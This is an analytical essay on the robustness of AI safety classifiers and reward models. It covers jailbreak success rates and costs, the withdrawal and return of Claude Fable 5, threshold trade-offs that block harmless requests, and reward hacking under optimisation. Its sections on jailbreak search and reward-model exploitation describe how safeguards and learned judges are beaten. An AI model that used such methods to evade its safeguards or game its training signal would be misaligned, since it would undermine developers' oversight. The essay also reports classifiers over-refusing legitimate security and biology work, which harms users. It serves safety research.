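At the exchange classifier's rate, a million comparable queries would produce about nine serious failures, and an attacker would need about 340,000 for a 95% chance of at least one serious failure. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts per hour. At that rate, 340,000 queries would take about 3,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for 75 people. That is a serious obstacle for one person, but a well-funded organisation could do it if the developer did nothing to stop it in the meantime.

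This calculation depends heavily on what "comparable" means. A failure rate per query averages over everyone who took part and everything they tried. If a thousand beginners joined the programme and found nothing, the rate would fall, even though the classifier would be no harder for an expert to beat. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, but the remaining users were not necessarily equally skilled.

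How often a jailbreak classifier fails depends on the attacker's skill. In the bounty programme for the cascade, no single jailbreak got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced that it had developed an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which summarises the newer research, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

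Timm and colleagues measured how much expertise can matter by testing 1,000 random combinations of 67 attack building blocks and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Most of the building blocks were adapted from public sources. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
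|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's success rate was about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, even though the models and the building blocks were the same. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any one model, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

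The rate also counts only discoveries. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without first making hundreds of thousands of queries, and it keeps working until the developer notices and fixes it. The developer's response time may therefore matter as much as the classifier's failure rate.

### Hours and dollars

Outside testers often measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, rather than counting failures. This lets them compare classifiers even when all of them eventually fail.

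The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding them was taking longer for some systems. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

This is real progress, though the comparison involves only two models, which the report doesn't name. The tester also broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but needed a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude any time other people spent developing the public attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

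The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects, so a good result in biology is weak evidence of robustness on other subjects. More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

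Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search with their toolkit would cost an average of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the likely cost for those models at more than $14,000, well over a hundred times the figure for Grok 4.5. An attacker can choose the model that costs least to break, so good safeguards on one model may only send the attacker to another.

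The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, not the price of a known attack. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the share that works is probably below 0.3%, so a random search would probably need more than 330 attempts per success. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. Even if only 0.1% of them worked, there would be 100,000 universal jailbreaks for a better search to find.

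All the attacks in this test were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks are often more powerful, and Timm and colleagues have left them for later versions. FAR.AI describes its result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety". AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that one of the two, Claude Fable 5, had been off the market for part of June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been addressed.

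Static tests are still useful for finding weak safeguards, because a model that fails against old, public techniques would also fail against an attacker who adapts. Passing is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong, since the attacker may not have started searching for ways around them yet.

There is little sign so far that models become harder to attack as they become more intelligent, although Davies recalls that some people expected this because models would be able to recognise what an attacker was doing. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Targeted work on safeguards has made a much larger difference. This is further evidence against premise 3, since a model can become much better at ordinary tasks without becoming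 much harder to attack.

### Answers that are hard to label

It isn't always clear whether an attack has succeeded. Sharma and colleagues found that their grading system had difficulty telling general scientific knowledge from information that would help someone cause harm. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the scoring more than they defeated the classifiers, so the failure counts may include some answers of little use.

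A jailbreak can also make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Such answers might often mislead someone trying to build a weapon. But the drop in accuracy varies between attacks, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

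Grading errors can also hide successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human judgments of 600 attempts, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. Their reported jailbreak counts are therefore probably too low.

People don't always agree on which requests are misuse either. Timm and colleagues asked specialists to rate a sample of their most technical requests. The specialists largely agreed that those on biology, nuclear material and hacking were clear misuse, but their ratings for chemistry and explosives were more mixed. Because these requests didn't state a purpose, some could have come from someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

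Premise 4 is therefore weaker here than for pictures of birds and bicycles. The correct label can depend on who is asking and why, which the text may not reveal. The improved classifiers by Sharma and colleagues refused harmless requests about chemistry more often than other harmless requests. If a chemist and an attacker send the same question, no classifier that sees only the text can allow one and block the other. The developer has to choose which mistake to make, and may deliberately block many harmless requests to catch the harmful ones.

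## Claude Fable 5: blocking harmless requests to catch harmful ones

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with jailbreak classifiers that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that took the model off the market, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. The case tests premise 4, that the human label stays clear and correct on inputs an attacker chooses, because the people involved disagreed about whether the researchers had obtained anything harmful.

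### Release, withdrawal and return

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations because the model is skilled at hacking. Fable 5 has jailbreak classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

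At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests. Most questions about biology or chemistry triggered a fallback. External testers had not found a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the company about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described it to the US Treasury secretary on June 11. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Accounts of what followed differ. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive refused. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company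 got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

That evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, access to either model without approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

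Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials then demanded safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say such safeguards are currently impossible, because every model is vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak and nobody knows a technical fix. Anthropic takes a similar position in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and adds that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. A filter that blocked every request would meet the reported demand but make the model useless.

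The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder noted that users had already complained the first version was too restrictive. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

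The 99% figure covers one technique, which the developers had seen before they trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one. Repeated attempts could still get some answers through, but Anthropic says these may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution, and none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

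Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, goes further in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argues that the requests were ordinary defensive ones and that answering them was not a bypass at all. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The July classifier is partial evidence against this, since it blocks the technique almost every time, but its extra false positives are the kind of harm she predicted.

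The government disagreed. An official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". They said the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

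The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly. If people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose a similar risk.

That argument is sound, but it depends on whether the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities or only to harmless ones close to the boundary. The public evidence favors Anthropic's case about the outputs in the report. If weaker models can produce the same outputs, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to keep those outputs from attackers. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and from an expert it chose to consult. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

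Someone had found a gap within days of the release, so officials may also have wanted to know whether there were worse ones, which would have been a reasonable question. But a minor bypass is only weak evidence of a serious one, because Anthropic had designed the safeguards so that minor bypasses would be found before serious ones.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

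The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifier misses because they look slightly less suspicious than usual. It also means that an attacker who partly bypasses the classifier may get only harmless answers. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets answers to some specific dangerous requests, and a universal one. On June 30, Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor.

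In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
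| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, installing security updates | Allow, though the margin may still catch some |

An ability is "dual use" if it can serve either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that even the top category of techniques, which it prohibits, includes some that defenders regularly use. For example, defenders need ways of avoiding detection to test their own alarms. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders.

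### What a lower threshold costs

In a simple model of what a developer gains and loses by widening the margin, a classifier scores every request and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1.

With the threshold at 2, halfway between the two centres, the classifier misses 2.3% of harmful requests and blocks 2.3% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the misses to 0.13%, because a harmful request has to score at least three standard deviations below the average for harmful requests to get through, but it also raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 15.9%.

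Now suppose an attacker finds a way to reword harmful requests so that their scores drop by 2. The harmful scores are then centred on 2 instead of 4.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, no attack | Harmful requests missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.003% | 2.3% |

If the developer wants to miss only 2.3% of harmful requests even under attack, it has to block half of all harmless ones.

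The value of the margin depends heavily on whether anyone is attacking. In a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks about 136,000 more harmless requests. Without an attack, this catches only about two more harmful requests, with more than 60,000 additional false positives for each. If all 100 harmful requests come from the attacker, it catches about 34 more, with about 4,000 additional false positives for each. A developer who looked only at typical traffic would conclude that the margin was almost useless.

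The lower threshold still doesn't stop an attacker who can retry, since a 15.9% chance of success per try becomes 58% within five independent tries. This is why Anthropic combines its classifiers with other safeguards. For example, it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

The model assumes that scores follow bell curves, but real scores may not. It also assumes that every request is either harmless or harmful, which is wrong for many of the requests that Fable 5 blocks.

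### One request with two correct labels

Security firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester and a criminal may need the same exploit for the same software, and may ask for it in the same words. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request may not mention either, and an attacker can falsely claim to have permission.

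The text may be perfectly clear and still not contain the information that decides the label, so even careful people who see only the text can't label it correctly.

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who send a particular request intends harm. A classifier that reads only the text must treat them all alike. Allowing the request is right 99.99% of the time but helps every attacker, while blocking it refuses 9,999 legitimate users for each attacker stopped. Blocking is better only if helping one attacker does more than 9,999 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user. People who agree on all the facts about a request can still disagree about that ratio.

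Refusals can also do serious harm. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. Blocking such searches may leave some vulnerabilities open to an attacker with another tool. Dozens of security experts and executives made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

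Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about the pathogen or the venom could come from someone developing a medicine or someone planning to harm people. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

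Ambiguous requests may be only a small part of ordinary traffic, so people's labels can look reliable on a random sample, but an attacker will choose the ambiguous ones. Premise 4 therefore fails on the requests where a robust classifier most needs it to hold, and training on more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

The right label can also change over time. Anthropic treats finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't find it, and low-risk if they can. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, even if its wording and Fable 5's answer stay the same.

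### Grading jailbreaks by severity

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the release, and unrelated to Amazon's report, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic defines a real jailbreak as one that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something highly dangerous.

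Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
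- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

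Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

A shared scale would have given the two sides in June common terms, but it might not have settled their dispute. If weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. An official who believed the bypass had unlocked something other models lacked would have scored it higher. Someone still has to decide which models to compare and how much effort to put into testing each, and the developer has an interest in the result.

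### Reducing the false positives

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. On August 7, it announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

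The threshold example shows why an 85% reduction is hard to interpret by itself. If the classifier initially blocks 15.9% of harmless requests, an 85% reduction lowers that to 2.4%. A developer could achieve this just by raising the threshold from 1 to about 2, but the classifier would then miss 2.2% of harmful requests instead of 0.13%. To get the same reduction and still miss only 0.13%, the developer would need a classifier that separated the two groups better, with harmful scores centred on about 5 instead of 4.

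Anthropic says it made the classifier better at telling the groups apart. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. This is plausible, because the original rule was so broad that Anthropic could exempt many everyday health questions that are nothing like the dangerous ones. But the announcement has no figure for missed harmful requests, with or without an attack, to compare with the 85%.

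Blocking fell again with Fable 5.2, released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Better classifiers can't distinguish between two people who send identical text, so Anthropic also collects information about the sender. Security professionals and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that give them access to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can then give different answers to a verified tester and an anonymous user who ask for the same exploit. Gmail similarly judges mail partly by the sender's reputation. Attackers may respond by stealing or buying access to verified accounts, much as spammers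 opened accounts at respectable email services.

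## Learned models of human approval used as the target of a search

A search can find a classifier's errors even when nobody is attacking the classifier. AI companies train chatbots partly by having them write many answers, scoring each with a learned model of human approval, and adjusting the chatbots to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the learned model gives high scores to some bad answers, this training tends to find them.

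Developers call the learned model a reward model. To train one, they show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number R, and training adjusts it so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. For example, an answer that scores 2 points more than another should win about 88% of comparisons. The recorded comparisons are the typical inputs, and the chatbot's training takes the attacker's place.

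### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such a search can go before it does harm. Asking people to grade every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score is correct by definition, so premise 4 holds, as it does on the two spheres.

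The simplest search is best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the answers from what the chatbot normally writes. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made them. For best-of-n, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

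To derive this, let u be the share of the chatbot's answers that a given answer outscores. For an ordinary answer, every u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers. This equals ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. With 100 answers, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Selection therefore makes a typical chosen answer about 37 times as likely as before.

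Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gain in gold score is close to

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and

d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot's weights,

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

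| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

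Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. A common safeguard, penalising the chatbot for moving far from its starting point, had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

### Why the true score can fall

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score on average, but it still rises.

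The gold score can fall only if the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse than those scoring slightly lower. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

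An accuracy test may barely detect the problem. Suppose one answer in 100 is bad but uses a trick that gets it a higher proxy score than any honest answer, and the proxy ranks all the other answers perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one answer with the trick and one without, so the proxy ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. But a batch of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one with the trick, and the proxy then picks one of those. With 1,000 answers, it almost always picks a bad one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the general point that the outcome depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers, not its overall accuracy.

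### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The fall persists with newer models. Many developers now have a general language model score answers against a list of criteria, such as whether an answer is well organised. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights this way, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

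On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46% by step 600. On medical questions, it fell less, from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. Scoring each answer on a random half of the criteria, so that no single trick always raises the score, reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

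The stronger judge is also a language model and may be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. But a bias that grew as the answers changed could do this, and they can't fully rule it out.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on premise 3, that matching labels on typical inputs finds a robust classifier. Using a gold model trained on readers' votes, the study compared short-story judges that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched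 comparisons.

In one run, a reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model on about 83% of story pairs trained a writer whose rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The same judge without special training agreed on 60% of pairs, yet its writer finished slightly higher, at 542. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

The ratings also depend on the gold model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only runs 52.5% of the time, which is too close to even to show which were better. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line, a fault that a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss.

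Ratings in this experiment often fell modestly from peak to finish, by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 68% of comparisons with the final version in the first case and 59% in the second. Some of the drop is noise, because the peak is the highest of about 47 measurements.

The problem also affects other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality declines similarly when developers train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by having each choose the best of up to 405 answers. The standard type gave its choices higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard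 type's choices lowest.

More human comparisons raise the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits some of the results almost as well, and under it the same doubling would take only a million.

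### Searching for the worst errors and training on them

A search designed to find a reward model's worst errors finds far more of them than ordinary training does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They used it against three leading reward models. Human judges checked a sample of the results and found that the attacked models had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. When the researchers instead trained a chatbot for three times the optimal duration, the shares were only 18% to 24%.

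The errors were obvious. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots could also be trained against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The process took about three times as much computation as usual. Accuracy on a standard test rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the test score barely reflected the improvement in robustness.

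This is real progress, but the attack that eventually failed was the one whose results they had trained on. That attack also relies on the second reward model to detect bad answers, so it misses any error that both models make. A differently designed attack might still succeed, as such attacks did against several defences for images and chatbots.

### Yudkowsky's prediction and Christiano's reply

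If a learned judge still has errors that a search can find, a more capable AI system trained to satisfy the judge might find worse ones. In 2018, two AI risk researchers disagreed about whether better training would remove such errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Davis, quotes their exchange.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected functions learned from human-labelled data to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling. He wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not in any amount that could really exist. He also predicted that by the time people were trying to build general AI by machine learning, no competitive learning method would be free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

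Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human comparisons, replied that correctly classifying every altered version of a natural image probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He also expected developers to keep training on whatever strange inputs their system produced. He wanted to rule out only irreversible failures, and hoped a system could do this by keeping a wide margin around dangerous actions.

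Yudkowsky's prediction about timing has held up so far. AI companies are openly trying to build general AI, and a search much less capable than a powerful intelligence can find errors in their reward models.

Christiano's claim that enough resources would work is harder to test because he didn't say how much is enough. The scaling laws for CIFAR-10 photographs predict that adversarial training would come close to human robustness, but only after thousands of years of computation. This prediction is consistent with both his claim and Yudkowsky's view that no realistic amount of resources would work.

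Training repeatedly on new inputs helps, but perhaps not enough. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score, so the benefit grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The survey also reports that retraining slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.

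The two men were also partly discussing different threats. Christiano's prediction was about altered versions of natural images, while Yudkowsky's covered any input a powerful search might find. Robustness to small changes could keep improving without settling whether models would withstand such a search.

### Generating a face and maximising a face score

Some early writing on AI risk warned that leaving one thing out of a system's values could be catastrophic. For example, a powerful system that valued experiences but lacked an equivalent of boredom might repeat its favourite experience forever. Davis reports researcher Katja Grace's observation that image generators make convincing human faces without leaving out the nostrils, although nobody gave them a list of parts. Learned concepts, including concepts of human values, may therefore be more complete than those warnings assumed.

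A commenter on the essay replies that generating a face means producing another sample like the training data, which nobody would expect to cause strange errors. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest is a different task. When Helland and VanHoudnos raised an ordinary network's score for "ship", they got only a noisy image of a bird.

The boundary between the two tasks is gradual. Sampling only from answers with high scores is a form of optimisation, and best-of-n does almost exactly that. Drawing one answer involves no search, while the best of 100 usually comes from about the top few per cent by the proxy's ranking. Measurements by Gao and colleagues suggest that moderate selection helps and that the harm comes with stronger selection.

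A video game example in the comments shows why very strong selection is risky. If random button-pressing beats the first opponent less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ games, a million recorded games will contain no wins. A model could imitate those games perfectly without learning anything about what a win looks like, so asking it for a high-scoring game would give an unreliable result.

Grace's argument is good evidence that a network can learn a detailed concept from examples, but not that the network's score for that concept stays accurate when something maximises it. Davis makes the same distinction and warns against using a function that is nearly always right on natural inputs to drive an enormous search.

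### Evidence from robust image models

Davis, who says he is not an expert, nevertheless thinks the research on images favours Christiano. His main evidence is the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks on robust networks also worked on people. But later tests showed that a network can share features with people and still make many other errors.

Some commenters were more optimistic about scale. One cited a very large image classifier that went by an object's shape rather than its texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people and much less for older networks. Another asked whether size had caused this or whether developers had deliberately trained for it. Models that rely on shape can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as a supporter of the optimistic view agreed.

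A more serious objection is that adversarial training is harder to apply to values than to images. It needs a list of allowed changes and a correct label for each result, which for photographs is the original label. An AI system looking for plans that people would approve of isn't limited to small changes, so somebody would have to judge the unfamiliar plans it found. That would be slow and expensive, and people can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their gold model leaves out this kind of error because its labels are correct by definition.

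Another commenter doubts that a robust classifier exists for categories such as "profitable business plan", where a tiny change can reverse the outcome. Someone replies that each plan still leads to some outcome, so the problem is with the learning methods. But people can't reliably tell which business plans will succeed, so human judgment doesn't prove that a robust classifier is possible here, as it does for birds and bicycles. Judging whether an unfamiliar plan would turn out well is probably more like judging a business plan than recognising a bird.
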